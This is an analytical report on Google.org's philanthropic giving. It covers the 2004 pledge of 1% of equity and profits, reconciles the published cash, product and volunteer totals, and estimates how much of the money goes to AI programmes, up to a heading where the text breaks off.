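# Google.org's total giving over time and the share that goes to AI

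## What is Google.org, and what did Google promise to give?

Google.org is Google's philanthropic arm. It makes grants to nonprofits, schools and public bodies, lends them Google employees and gives them free use of Google's products. Shortly before Google went public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, promised investors that about 1% of the company's equity and profits would go towards addressing the world's problems. Google.org grew out of that promise and now reports nearly $6 billion in funding over its lifetime, some of it for work on artificial intelligence (AI).

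Most of Google.org is not legally a charity. It is a unit of the business with no separate legal existence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Blending Business and Charity* (2006). The exception was the Google Foundation, an ordinary tax-exempt foundation that Google funded with $90 million in 2005 and placed under Google.org. People often use the two names interchangeably, which makes the money hard to add up.

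Cash giving is money that Google pays to an outside organisation. A matching gift is a company donation that follows an employee's own. In 2010, Google matched up to $6,000 a year per employee and added $50 for every five hours of volunteering, according to *Do No Evil*, an article by the journalist Suzie Boss in Stanford Social Innovation Review. In-kind giving is a donated product to which Google assigns a dollar value, chiefly free search advertising through its Ad Grants programme (formerly Google Grants). Volunteer support is staff time. Its most intensive form is the Google.org Fellowship, in which employees work full-time for a nonprofit or public body for up to six months.

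### Why a company unit?

Page and Brin first planned a conventional foundation. A year later, in Google's *2004 Founders' Letter*, they told shareholders that they wanted to combine donations with investments in "socially progressive companies" and influence on public policy, and that they had picked the broader name Google.org to fit. That mix is awkward for a private foundation in the United States. A foundation pays little tax, and in return the law bars it from most lobbying and limits its stakes in businesses. A unit of a company escapes those limits, so it could fund start-ups, team up with venture capitalists and lobby Congress, but it would also pay tax, according to a New York Times article reprinted in Edge's *Philanthropy Google's Way* (2007). In *For-Profit Philanthropy* (2009), the legal scholar Dana Brakman Reiser called the arrangement "for-profit philanthropy" and treated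 it as a new model, different in structure and scale from the giving that companies had long done on the side.

The drawback is that nothing in law ties the money to its purpose. Marcus Owens, who had run the tax authority's division for exempt organisations, told the New York Times that it was "at the beck and call of the board of directors and shareholders", in a passage that TaxProf Blog quoted. Directors could take it back in a bad year. Carol Cone, a consultant on corporate giving, thought that the publicity would stop them. If they dipped into the money, she told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, "they would absolutely be crucified". Joel Fleishman, a professor of public policy at Duke University, argued that the model works only where the people who control a company are keen on doing good. Page and Brin did largely control Google. They told investors in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*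 that they and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would hold 37.6% of the votes after the share sale. So the promise depended on their staying interested, and on their not changing their minds about what it was for. (Within five years Google had turned Google.org from grants towards engineering projects.)

### What outsiders can see

A US private foundation must list its grants by recipient and amount in a public annual return, Form 990-PF. A company does not have to publish such a list of its own giving. Curt Weeden, who led an association of corporate giving professionals, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2006 that without some openness, Google.org's work would be "suspect even if they're not doing anything wrong". Boss wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that Google.org went through the same internal budgeting as any other cost centre at Google and did not have to track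 its spending publicly.

Most companies give without a foundation, largely to avoid the paperwork, as NextBillion (2005) noted when Google announced its plans. But Google, unlike most companies, had promised its shareholders a specific percentage, and it then put most of the spending where outsiders could not check that percentage themselves.

In 2009, the Foundation awarded $1.3 million, so its public return covered less than 1% of the $170 million that Google claimed to have given across the company. The Foundation's grants were much larger in some other years. InfluenceWatch, a partisan website that tracks funding for left-wing causes, cites the Foundation's 2016 return for grants of more than $79 million. Of that, $59 million went to the Tides Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor recommends grants to other charities later). The Foundation's return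 does not have to name the charities that then received money from Tides. Grants of $79 million in a single year would have used up most of the original $90 million, which suggests that Google added money to the Foundation at some point.

The Foundation may no longer exist. *Google Foundation*, an undated listing on the investor feed Premier Alts, describes it as dissolved, but I would want better evidence before relying on that.

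### The terms of the promise

In 2004, Page and Brin wrote that they intended to give the planned foundation significant resources, including employee time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form". Larry Brilliant, Google.org's first executive director, said in a talk transcribed in STVP's *Recruiting More Orgs* (2024) that "we stole the idea" from the software company Salesforce. He said such a promise has to come early because once a company is public, its money belongs to the shareholders. Salesforce also pledged 1% of staff time, but Google never set a figure for time. In 2010, Google could not tell Boss how much time its staff had given, and she thought it was probably less than 1%.

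Firmer terms came in October 2005 from Sheryl Sandberg, then a Google vice president who was helping to set up Google.org. As Sandberg (2005), in *About Google.org*, laid them out, the promise had two parts:

- **Equity.** Google committed 3 million shares, which was 1% of the shares outstanding after the public offering. It would "donate and invest" this amount over as much as 20 years, a window that closed in October 2025.
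- **Profit.** Google would take 1% of each year's profits and donate and invest that too.

The first steps were the $90 million for the Foundation and up to $175 million over three years for the rest of Google.org. Sandberg expected no further donations to the Foundation for the foreseeable future. When her statement caused some confusion a few months later, Google spokesman Steve Langdon confirmed to Search Engine Watch's *No More Google Foundation Funding For "Foreseeable Future," Says Google* that the 1% would also pay for other Google.org work. Google had intended the money for a foundation in 2004, but by early 2006 it could go to whatever Google chose to include in Google.org.

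"In some form" meant that Google could give cash instead of shares. It counted its cash gift to the Foundation as about 300,000 of the 3 million shares, according to techpartner.news' *Google funds social entreprenuer program*. That works out to roughly $300 a share, close to the market price that week.

"Donate and invest" is looser still, because an investment, unlike a grant, may be returned, possibly with a profit. Google.org invested $10 million in eSolar, a company working on solar thermal power. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Change and Poverty Top Google's Giving Priorities* reported that any returns would go to further Google.org work. Sandberg's terms allow the full $10 million to count towards the pledge, though stricter accounting might not. They do not specify whether the same money could count again if Google.org got it back and spent it a second time.

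The terms are also unclear about free products. Sandberg listed Google Grants, which had donated $33 million in advertising by then, among Google.org's projects, but she did not include advertising in either 1%.

### What the promise would have cost

The terms are specific enough to price, roughly. What follows is an independent estimate and not a figure from Google.

Google, and from 2015 its parent company Alphabet, reported about $540 billion in net income for 2005 to 2024. The profit half of the promise, one percent of that income, is $5.4 billion, about two thirds of which falls in the last five years.

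The value of the equity half of the pledge depends on when Google counts the shares as given. Sandberg wrote that the dollar value would rise and fall with the stock price, so a fixed sum does not fit the terms very well. A low estimate fixes the value at the closing price on the day she announced the terms. That price was $306.10, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article reproduced in Newswatch's *Google lays out plan to change the world*, which makes the 3 million shares worth $918 million.

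On a high reading, Google gives 150,000 shares a year for 20 years, each valued at the average price in the year it is given. Each share in effect became two in 2014, and each of those became 20 in 2022, so the original 150,000 shares a year are now 6 million. At an average price of about $165 in 2024, that year's shares alone are worth $990 million, more than the whole pledge on the low reading.

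| Years | Net income | 1% of net income | Equity, high reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005–2009 | $19.5 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2010–2014 | $56.3 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 2015–2019 | $113.6 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 2020–2024 | $350.2 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Total | $539.6 billion | $5.4 billion | $5.9 billion |

The two halves total between about $6.3 billion and $11.3 billion. The income figures are rounded from the company's reported results. The share prices are approximate yearly averages, so the last column could be off by several percent.

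The total depends far more on timing than on rounding, though. In 2005, while the share price was low, Google counted 300,000 shares toward the pledge at once, two years' worth on the even schedule. Had it continued at that pace, it would have used up the whole equity pledge by about 2015, before most of the rise in the share price, and the total would be near the bottom of the range. Sandberg's "as much as 20 years" allowed Google to finish early. Timing can't reduce the profit half in the same way, because it is 1% of each year's profit, including the very profitable recent years.

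### Google's statements that it kept the promise

Google has said more than once that it was meeting the pledge. Jacquelline Fuller, then Google.org's advocacy director, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that charitable giving, in-kind donations and Google Grants came to $170 million in 2009, "which meets our 1 percent, 1 percent goal". In January 2011 Google said that the company as a whole was meeting its 1% goal. That month, Google's *Tech for good* (2011) reported that the company gave more than $145 million to nonprofits and academic institutions in 2010, or more than $184 million including Google Grants, Google.org's technology projects and in-kind products.

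These claims can be checked for 2009 and 2010. Google's profit in 2009 was $6.5 billion, so the profit half required $65 million. One year's portion of the equity half adds $46 million on the low reading or about $66 million on the high one, for a total of $111 million or about $131 million. Google's $170 million exceeds both totals. But Google also described its 2009 giving as around $100 million plus in-kind support, and $100 million falls short on either reading. For 2010, the same calculation gives a requirement of $131 million to $165 million. The $184 million figure exceeds that range, but the $145 million figure is enough only on the low reading.

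So I think Google's claim holds for those years if free advertising and products count, and is doubtful if they don't. The earlier years are harder to judge, because Google told Boss it had no tally of its giving before 2009. She also pointed out that only a fraction of the $170 million had come through Google.org, which Google had presented as the centre of its philanthropy. Scholarships, academic grants, holiday gifts and matching gifts made up much of the rest.

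InfluenceWatch, which lists a 2017 interview with Fuller in Philanthropy magazine among its sources, later reported that the Google Foundation had received 1% of net profits since 2004. That is very unlikely to be true of the Foundation itself, given what Sandberg and Langdon said about its funding. It makes more sense as a claim about Google.org as a whole, since the site uses the two names interchangeably. One percent of Alphabet's 2016 net income of $19.5 billion would have been about $195 million. Even then, the claim covers only the promised share of profits and leaves out the 3 million shares, which could have cost anywhere from under $1 billion to nearly $6 billion.

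## How much has Google.org given, and what do the totals count?

Google.org's most recent total is nearly $6 billion in funding from 2004 to 2024, including employees' own donations. The company's own cash probably comes to between $3.5 billion and $4.7 billion, less than the estimated cost of the 1% pledge. Google.org separately reports more than $18 billion in donated products. Much of this is free advertising, which Google values at advertising prices rather than at what it costs to provide.

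The table lists the main public figures for cash giving. They are not directly comparable because some cover only Google.org, some cover the whole company, and the recent ones also include employees' donations.

| Date of figure | Amount | Period | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2008 | $75.4 million | Since 2004 | Google.org grants |
| March 2010 | $100 million | 2009 | Giving by the whole company, without in-kind gifts |
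| January 2011 | $145 million | 2010 | Gifts to nonprofits and academic institutions |
| January 2011 | $184 million | 2010 | The $145 million plus Google Grants, Google.org technology projects and in-kind products |
| December 2011 | $115 million | 2011 | Funding for nonprofits and academic institutions |
| April 2017 | $140 million | Per year | Google.org and the Google Foundation |
| August 2017 | $100 million | Per year | Google.org's charitable giving |
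| October 2017 | $1 billion | Next five years | Grants promised, alongside 1 million volunteer hours |
| End of 2017 | $260 million | 2017 | Giving by Google and its employees |
| 2022 | Over $2 billion | Since 2017 | Cash grants and employee contributions |
| September 2024 | Nearly $6 billion | Last ten years | Cash from Google.org and employees |
| 2025 | Nearly $6 billion | 2004–2024 | Funding from Google.org and employees |

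### Annual giving up to 2017

The earliest figures are small partly because they leave out giving by most of the company. Boulton (2008), in *Google as Global Good Samaritan*, put Google.org's grants since 2004 at $75.4 million. In 2010, the Stanford Social Innovation Review put Google.org's grants and investments since 2005 at $100 million. Google gave about that much in 2009 alone, according to Trachtenberg (2010), in *Google Philanthropy*, but that figure covers the whole company's giving, including $22 million in holiday donations. Company-wide giving rose to $145 million in 2010, by Google's count. It fell to $115 million in 2011, Google (2011) reported that December, although profits rose.

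Sources give three quite different annual figures for 2017. In April, HuffPost reported that Google.org and the Google Foundation gave $140 million a year, of which $50 million went to the developing world. In August, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *At Google, She Oversees $100 Million in Giving* (2017) put Google.org's giving at about $100 million a year. At the end of the year, Google's *Wrapping up a year of impact with holiday giving* (2017) put the annual figure at more than $260 million.

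Employee giving programmes account for much of the gap. Google's year-end post listed $120 million in grants and nearly $97 million through the matching programme, counting both employees' gifts and the company's match. It also listed a $30 million holiday fund and over $20 million from Giving Week, a campaign in which employees match each other's donations. These four items add up to about $267 million, so they may well make up the whole total, perhaps with a little overlap. The best figure for grants alone is $120 million.

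### The $1 billion pledge

In October 2017, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised $1 billion in grants over five years and 1 million hours of employee volunteering. Google.org described this as a "5-year goal" on its page *Our $1 billion commitment to create more opportunity for everyone*.

The money meant an average of $200 million a year in grants, two thirds more than Google gave in 2017. The 1 million volunteer hours over five years meant 200,000 a year, fewer than the over 220,000 hours employees volunteered in 2017.

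In 2022, Google announced that it had "doubled that goal", with more than $2 billion given since 2017. But the new figure included "employee contributions", while the pledge had covered only grants. Google and its employees were already giving $260 million a year in 2017, which would have come to $1.3 billion over five years with no growth.

In 2017 grants made up 46% of the total, or 58% with the holiday fund. If those shares held, between $0.9 billion and $1.2 billion of the $2 billion was grants. The pandemic may have raised the share, because Google described its response as its biggest ever mobilisation of resources. So Google probably met its original pledge or came close, but the published figures do not show that it gave twice the amount pledged. An undated Google page listed "$2 billion in cash" without mentioning employees.

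### Two totals of nearly $6 billion

In September 2024, Google wrote that Google.org and Google's employees had provided nearly $6 billion in cash "in the last 10 years alone". The following year, Google.org's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) reported a total of nearly $6 billion since 2004. If both statements were exact, Google would have given almost nothing in its first decade of philanthropy. But according to the table, it gave at least $435 million before 2012, excluding 2008. The imprecision of "nearly" could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

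The 20-year version is more plausible. Google called 2017 a record year, so giving in each earlier year should be below $260 million. If the total covers ten years, giving from late 2014 to 2016 was at most about $0.6 billion. Subtracting that and the $2 billion reported in 2022 leaves more than $3 billion for the next two to three years, or roughly $1.2 billion a year, which is three times the rate of the previous five years. If the total covers 20 years, giving after the 2022 announcement would have averaged only about $0.7 billion a year.

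Even $0.7 billion a year is a steep rise from about $0.4 billion. Part of the rise may come from a wider count, since the $2 billion went "to nonprofits" while the 2025 total also covers universities. Google.org reports giving more than $900 million for academic research over its lifetime. Google has also broadened its definition of funding elsewhere. Google's *Economic Impact* (2025), which gives figures for each US state, defines funding as "cash grants, social impact funding, employee donations, and gift match". An earlier edition has the same list without "social impact funding". The change may be minor, since the figure for Iowa is more than $5 million in both editions.

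Google.org does not seem to have published a newer total. In May 2026, the web version of the report, *2025 Google.org Impact Report* (2025), still listed nearly $6 billion. In October 2026, the Google.org homepage, *Google's philanthropy*, listed no total and linked to the same report. The $6 billion total therefore leaves out all giving after 2024.

### What is inside the $6 billion

According to the *Impact Report 2025*, Google's employees have given nearly $2.5 billion in "personal donations with company match". This is almost certainly part of the $6 billion, because that total counts money from both Google.org and employees. The $2.5 billion is about 42% of the total, which is consistent with the matching programme's 37% share of giving in 2017.

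The wording doesn't make clear whether the $2.5 billion includes Google's match of employee donations. If not, the company gave the other $3.5 billion. If so, and Google matched donations dollar for dollar, about half of the $2.5 billion was company money and Google's total is about $4.7 billion. The higher figure looks more likely, because Google counted both employee donations and its match in 2017. But Google capped its match at $6,000 per employee that year, so its share of the $2.5 billion could be somewhat under half.

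Neither figure reaches the $6.3 billion to $11.3 billion that the 1% pledge would have cost. Even $4.7 billion falls short of the $5.4 billion for the profit half alone. So Google has kept the pledge only if something besides these cash gifts counts toward it, such as investments, staff time or free products. Pichai described the pledge in roughly those terms in 2017, saying that 1% of profits since 2005 had gone to finding nonprofits and helping them with "funding, tools, and volunteers".

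Google may not have paid out all of the $6 billion by the end of 2024. The total includes Google.org's recent $120 million AI Opportunity Fund, which pays for training in AI skills. A fund of that size usually pays out over several years, so part of it was probably still unpaid.

The report gives no full breakdown by year or recipient. Besides the $900 million for academic research, it lists $310 million through the Google.org Impact Challenges, which are open competitions for nonprofits, and nearly $200 million for crisis relief. Together with the $2.5 billion from the matching programme, these come to $3.9 billion, or less if matched gifts to disaster relief are counted twice. At least $2 billion falls outside these four categories.

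Google's *Economic Impact* shows funding for 25 states and Washington, D.C., that adds up to about $3.4 billion, including more than $1.4 billion for California. These figures extend to a later date than the $6 billion total, but they suggest that over half of the money went to organisations in the United States. Some of those organisations, such as the Tides Foundation, pass money on, so the final recipients may be in other countries.

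According to the report's methodology page, the figures come from Google.org's own administrative records, self-reports from the organisations it funds and other direct communication with them. The funding data cover 2004 to 2024, and the data on results, such as people trained or jobs created, begin in 2017. The page does not mention an outside audit, define "funding" or explain how Google.org treats money promised but not yet paid. It warns that the periods covered depend on when each set of records begins, so the totals may miss some giving in the early years.

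### Volunteer hours

According to the report, employees volunteered 3.8 million hours and Google.org Fellows contributed more than 500,000 hours. The report's combined total is more than 4.4 million hours. The two figures add up to 4.3 million, and rounding could explain the difference.

Google has also converted volunteer hours into years in two ways. In 2022 it described its employees' volunteering since 2017 as "the equivalent of 160 years worth of time". Google's page with the $2 billion figure gives 1.4 million volunteer hours, which divided by 160 is 8,750 hours a year, close to the 8,760 hours in a year of 24-hour days. In 2025 Google.org described 4.4 million hours as "2,100 working years", or about 2,095 hours a year, roughly 40 hours a week.

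The later total is only about three times as many hours as the 2022 total, and it covers 20 years instead of five. The two statements appear to show a 13-fold increase because they use different units. In working years, the 2022 figure would have been about 670.

It is unclear how much of this time Google paid for. Fellows presumably receive their normal salaries. Ordinary volunteering mixes paid and unpaid time. Google (2014) wrote that employees could use 20 hours of work time a year to volunteer, and that they had volunteered 130,000 hours in 2013. Google had more than 40,000 employees by then, so the paid allowance could have covered all those hours several times over. In 2011, by contrast, Google reported 40,000 hours of employees' "own volunteer time".

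Google's volunteering total is also hard to reconcile with what it has said about "20 percent time", a custom that lets employees spend a fifth of their working week on a side project. Jacquelline Fuller, by then Google.org's president, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that more than 2,000 employees had given at least that share of their work time to Google.org projects in 2016. If they had all done so for a full year, they would have given more than 800,000 hours, nearly four times the total Google reported for all volunteering in 2017. Either most of the projects lasted much less than a year or Google left this time out of its count.

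None of this changes the scale of the giving much. Google.org puts no dollar value on the 4.4 million hours, but at $100 each they would be worth $440 million.

### Donated products

Valuation makes a much bigger difference to the $18 billion in products. The largest identifiable part is Ad Grants, which gives eligible nonprofits up to $10,000 each a month in free search advertising. Their ads appear beside the results when people search for related terms, and each click uses up some of the allowance.

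Google gave more than $7 billion in Ad Grants between 2017 and its 2022 announcement. For 2022 alone, Google's *Ad Grants* reports more than $1.8 billion for over 65,000 nonprofits. Each received an average of about $2,300 a month, less than a quarter of the maximum. An undated Google page puts the total since 2003 at over $10 billion. The rest of the $18 billion includes software such as Workspace for Nonprofits, email and office tools that now come with Google's AI assistant, Gemini.

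To value the advertising, Google adds up the amount that recipients "spent", meaning how much of their free allowance they used. This is a kind of list price. It can differ a great deal from the market value, which is what a paying advertiser would have given for the same space, and from the cost to Google. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a charity uses its whole $10,000 on 5,000 clicks at $2 each:

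- **List price:** $10,000, the amount that would go into Google's total.
- **Market value:** $2,500, if the ads ran in less prominent positions for which paying advertisers would have offered only 50 cents a click.
- **Cost to Google:** $420, if showing the ads cost $20 and they took 200 clicks away from advertisers who would have paid $2 each.

The gap between list price and market value is plausible because free ads have not always competed on equal terms with paid ads. In *Google Gives Back*, an old post on the programme, Davis explained that Google assigned each free ad a value of $1 per click, so the ads were less likely to appear near the top for popular search terms. Google's real cost per ad is not public.

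Google has probably changed how it counts its giving at least once. Its non-cash support in 2010 came to $39 million, the difference between $184 million and $145 million. The advertising it donated through Google Grants should have been worth much more than that by itself. The program's running total rose from $273.3 million in April 2008 (Schroeder, *Happy birthday, Google Grants*, 2008) to $625 million in March 2010 (Trachtenberg), or about $180 million a year. The $39 million also had to cover Google.org's technology projects, which employed about 90 people.

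For 2011, Google reported more than $1 billion of in-kind support, at least 25 times as much as the year before. Actual growth cannot account for most of the increase. The 2011 figure included Google Apps for Education, free software for schools and universities, which may explain a large part of it. The 2010 figure may have valued support at cost instead of list price, but Google did not explain how it calculated either figure.

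The $18 billion seems to follow the 2011 method. If we assume $1 billion a year from 2011 to 2016, the reported $7 billion for the next five years, and about $1.8 billion a year from 2022 to 2024, the total is roughly $18 billion. The 2010 method would give a far smaller figure.

Standard guidance offers two alternatives to list price. Under US accounting rules, a charity records donated goods and advertising at fair value, which is close to market value in the example above, and shows them separately from cash. It records donated services only if they create or improve an asset, or if they need specialist skills that the charity would otherwise have had to buy. Companies that follow Business for Societal Impact, a widely used framework for reporting corporate giving, instead value products at what they cost the company and staff time at payroll cost, counting only time within paid working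 hours. Both approaches would normally count a Google.org Fellow's work building software for a charity, but would exclude an employee's weekend beach clean-up.

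## How much of the giving goes to AI?

Google.org says it had given more than $265 million to AI projects by the end of 2024. That is about 4% of its nearly $6 billion total, or 6% to 8% of the cash the company itself gave. The figure probably leaves out the AI Opportunity Fund for skills training. Including the fund raises the share of company cash to between 8% and 13%. The share was probably higher in 2025 and 2026, very roughly 10% to 20%, but that estimate is based on announcements because Google.org publishes no yearly figures.

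The table lists the main programmes that Google.org describes as being for AI. The amounts are commitments, so Google may not have paid all the money yet.

| Announced | Programme | Amount | Recipients | Kind of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | AI Impact Challenge | $25 million | 20 | Applying AI |
| 2022 | AI for the Global Goals | $25 million | 15 | Applying AI |
| 2023 | Digital Futures Project, first round | About $20 million | No count given | Research |
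| 2024 | Generative AI Accelerator, first round | $20 million | 21 | Applying AI |
| 2024 | AI Opportunity Fund, United States | $75 million | No count given | Teaching skills |
| 2024 | AI Opportunity Fund, global | $120 million (may include the $75 million) | No count given | Teaching skills |
| 2024 | Academic research on responsible AI | $40 million | No count given | Research |
| 2024 | AI Collaboratives | Over $47 million | No count given | Applying AI |
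| 2024 | Generative AI Accelerator, second round | $30 million | 20 | Applying AI |
| 2024 | AI for Science fund | $20 million | 12 | Applying AI |
| 2026 | Impact Challenge: AI for Science | $36 million | 17 | Applying AI |
| 2026 | Impact Challenge: AI for Government Innovation | $30 million | 15 | Applying AI |
| 2026 | Digital Futures, second round | $15 million | No count given | Research |

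Together with a few smaller grants from 2026, these commitments total $450 million to $525 million. About half is for applying AI to social problems, about a third for teaching AI skills, and the rest for research on AI and its effects.

### Applying AI to social problems

The first programme, the AI Impact Challenge, was an open competition, a format Google.org has used often since. Google received 2,602 applications from 119 countries and chose 20. The winners got an average of $1.25 million each, plus mentoring from Google's AI experts. One winner, the counselling service Crisis Text Line, wanted to connect people in crisis with counsellors faster. Another, Makerere University in Uganda, planned to track and predict air pollution with cheap sensors.

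Another winner, the Indian nonprofit Wadhwani AI, built an app that identifies cotton pests from farmers' photos. Google.org gave it $2 million for this work and lent it nine employees for six months. According to the *Impact Report 2025*, farmers' profits have since risen by 20% and pesticide use has fallen by 25%, but the report does not explain what either figure is compared with. In 2022, Google.org held a second competition, AI for the Global Goals, for projects that advance the United Nations' development goals. Three of its 15 recipients had also won the first competition: Wadhwani AI, Makerere University and the human rights group HURIDOCS.

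The Generative AI Accelerators support nonprofits that use AI systems that can produce text or images. The first accelerator gave 21 nonprofits funding and six months of technical help, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Two Decades In, Google.org Reimagines Its Role in the A.I. Era* (2024). Carter's *Here’s the next cohort of the Google.org Accelerator* (2025) describes the 20 projects in the second, including an assistant for nurse-midwives who manage high-risk pregnancies and a tool that makes cancer treatment guidelines easier to use.

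Each AI Collaborative brings several organisations together to work on one problem. Google.org had provided over $20 million for food security by the end of 2024 and committed over $27 million for wildfires. The wildfire money includes $13 million for FireSat, a planned group of satellites meant to spot fires as small as five metres across within 20 minutes. Much of that presumably pays for satellites, but all of it counts as AI funding.

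Google.org next funded science. *Google.org's $20 million fund for AI and science* (Johnson, 2024) announced a fund whose 12 recipients are studying questions that include how malaria parasites develop drug resistance and how to cut methane from cows. In February 2026, Google opened a second science competition with $30 million (Google, 2026). By October the amount had grown to $36 million, which was awarded for work on climate and health, according to *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs* (Johnson, 2026).

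The government competition pairs each recipient with public bodies. One of the 15 projects in *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge* turns confusing official letters into plain language. Another speeds up free tax filing for low-income households in the United States.

### Teaching AI skills

In April 2024, Google's president, Ruth Porat, launched the $75 million US AI Opportunity Fund to offer free training to one million Americans through nonprofits and schools (Porat 2024, *Our newest investments in infrastructure and AI skills*). That September, Sundar Pichai announced a $120 million global fund at the United Nations, according to The Decoder's *Google commits $120 million to global AI education*. It is unclear whether the $120 million includes the $75 million for the United States.

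Google.org has also paid for AI education through individual grants, some of which may come out of these funds. The Raspberry Pi Foundation received $10 million to reach more than 2 million young people in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The ASEAN Foundation received $5 million to teach AI skills to 5.5 million people in Southeast Asia. In September 2026, Google.org committed $4 million to the nonprofit Digital Promise to train teachers (Johnson, 2026, *Expanding free AI training for educators*).

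Funding per person varies so much that "trained" cannot mean the same thing in each case. The US fund works out to about $75 per learner, the Raspberry Pi grant to $5 and the ASEAN grant to less than $1.

### Research on AI, including safety and governance

The Digital Futures Project pays think tanks and universities to study AI's effects. *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (Johnson, 2026) announced another $15 million for the project in April 2026 and put the total since 2023 at over $35 million. The new round covers work and the economy, innovation and infrastructure, and "security and governance". In September 2024, Google also promised $40 million over the following year for academic research that "develops AI responsibly".

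Doctoral fellowships are harder to classify. Google.org is giving $13 million to support its 2026 PhD fellows, including 148 new ones (Yeh, 2026, *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows*). The fellowships cover computer science as well as AI (Rojas, 2026, *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research*), so only part of the money belongs in an AI total.

Very little of the money is labelled for AI safety (preventing AI systems from causing serious harm) or AI governance (the rules and institutions that control them). The clearest case is the "security and governance" part of Digital Futures. If it received a third of the whole $35 million, that would be about $12 million, or 2% to 3% of the AI commitments. This estimate may be too high, because "security" here includes using AI to protect critical institutions, which is different from making AI itself safe.

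Some of the $40 million for responsible AI may also have gone to safety, but Google did not say how much. Safety does not seem to be a priority elsewhere. Of the 82 winning projects in the AI Impact Challenge, AI for the Global Goals, the second Generative AI Accelerator, the AI for Science fund and the government competition, none is mainly about AI safety or governance.

### AI's share of the total

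In September 2024, Google.org reported more than $200 million in funding over five years for organisations using AI on social problems. The *Impact Report 2025*, which uses data up to the end of 2024, raised this total to more than $265 million and also reported 200,000 hours of free technical help.

An increase of about $65 million in under four months is surprisingly large. Part of it may come from the longer period, since the $25 million AI Impact Challenge was announced in 2018 and may fall outside the five years. The $47 million AI Collaboratives could explain most of the rest. If so, the total includes some money Google.org had promised but not yet paid.

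The definition is also loose. In November 2024 Johnson described the same $200 million as support for organisations using AI in "their scientific work", a narrower category than social problems. Both descriptions leave out most skills training. The $265 million also appears in the report's chapter on science, while the AI Opportunity Fund appears mainly in the chapter on skills, so the $265 million probably excludes the fund. The table below adds it.

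| What counts as AI | Amount | Share of the $6 billion | Share of the company's own cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google.org's own AI total | $265 million | 4% | 6–8% |
| With the AI Opportunity Fund, if the $120 million includes the US fund | $385 million | 6% | 8–11% |
| With the AI Opportunity Fund, if the US fund is separate | $460 million | 8% | 10–13% |

The last column uses the earlier estimate of $3.5 billion to $4.7 billion. The figures in the lower two rows are somewhat too high because they count the whole fund, including any money still unpaid at the end of 2024.

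Some of the $900 million for academic research also went to AI. Counting all of it would bring AI's share of the $6 billion to 23%, but that is an upper limit, since the research also covers many other areas of computing.

All these percentages understate AI's share in recent years. The $6 billion goes back to 2004, but Google.org didn't start funding AI projects for social purposes until 2018. The totals discussed earlier imply that Google and its employees gave roughly $2.5 billion before then. The $265 million is about 8% of the remaining $3.5 billion, compared with 4% of the whole. Even that 8% is an average over 2018 to 2024, when AI funding rose steeply. The first AI programme was worth $25 million, and Google.org committed more than ten times that to AI in 2024 alone.

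### The pace in 2025 and 2026

Neither the *Impact Report 2025* nor any of the main AI announcements gives AI's share of Google.org's annual budget. The best available guide is the sum of what Google.org has announced since the start of 2025.

| Announcement | Amount | New commitment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI training for nonprofits, March 2025 | $10 million | No, part of the $75 million US fund |
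| Generative AI Accelerator, June 2025 | $30 million | No, promised in 2024 |
| AI for Science fund, January 2026 | $20 million | No, promised in 2024 |
| Digital Futures, April 2026 | $15 million | Yes |
| Digital Promise, September 2026 | $4 million | Yes |
| Georgia Tech, October 2026 | $5 million | Yes |
| AI for Science challenge, October 2026 | $36 million | Yes |
| AI for Government Innovation, 2026 | $30 million | Yes |
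| PhD fellowships, November 2026 | $13 million | Yes |
| Grants in Colombia, November 2026 | $1 million | Yes |
| Total | $164 million | $104 million is new |

The total is a little too high, partly because the Colombian grants announced in *15 years of investing in Colombia's talent and future* (Frias, 2026) also support small businesses, rural youth and disaster relief.

The AI announcements average $82 million a year over two years, or $52 million counting only new commitments. Google and its employees were giving about $0.7 billion a year in the period to 2024. Perhaps $0.4 billion to $0.55 billion of that was the company's own cash. If that pace has continued, AI accounts for 9% to 20% of the company's cash giving.

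The true figure could well be higher. The table doesn't include the AI projects Google.org announced in 2026 with rural health clinics, manufacturing workers and educators in Africa. Google separately advertises $1 billion "to support AI education and job training", but doesn't specify how much is cash from Google.org rather than products or spending by other parts of the company. If a quarter of it were Google.org cash, that would exceed everything in the table combined.

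New AI commitments nevertheless seem to have peaked in 2024. Even if the global AI Opportunity Fund includes the US one, the programmes announced that year total about $280 million, well over twice the new commitments in the following two years. Payments have not necessarily fallen, since money promised in 2024 may still be going out in 2026. A few large multi-year funds can also make one year look exceptional.

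### Why the trend is hard to measure

Money can be paid long after it is promised. Google.org announced the $20 million AI for Science fund in November 2024, but Google didn't publish *We’re announcing the 12 recipients of our AI for Science fund* until 14 months later. Georgia Tech (2026) reported a $5 million commitment to help scientists use AI, of which it had received $2.25 million for the first year. The grant adds $5 million to the first year's total if commitments are counted, or $2.25 million if payments are counted.

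Google.org does not seem to use a single counting method. The *Impact Report 2025* has a cut-off of December 2024, but it counts $50 million "provided" to 41 nonprofits through the accelerators. Google.org did not name 20 of those nonprofits until June 2025.

Double counting is another risk, because Google.org often announces a fund and later announces grants from it. The $75 million US fund includes a $17 million programme to teach nonprofits AI skills, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and a $3.5 million grant to an institute for veterans. In March 2025 Google announced $10 million from the same fund to train nonprofits, and that money may be part of the $17 million. Adding up all four announcements would give $105.5 million, which is 41% too much.

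A yearly list of grants, with the amount paid and the purpose of each, would solve both problems, but it would not settle what counts as AI. Applicants have an obvious reason to include AI in their proposals when the funding is for AI. *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*, Google's report on its first competition, noted that some applicants proposed machine learning (software that learns from examples) where something simpler would have been faster and cheaper. Several wanted to use it to match people with legal information, which a system of fixed rules would have done nearly as well.

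### The Goodwill example

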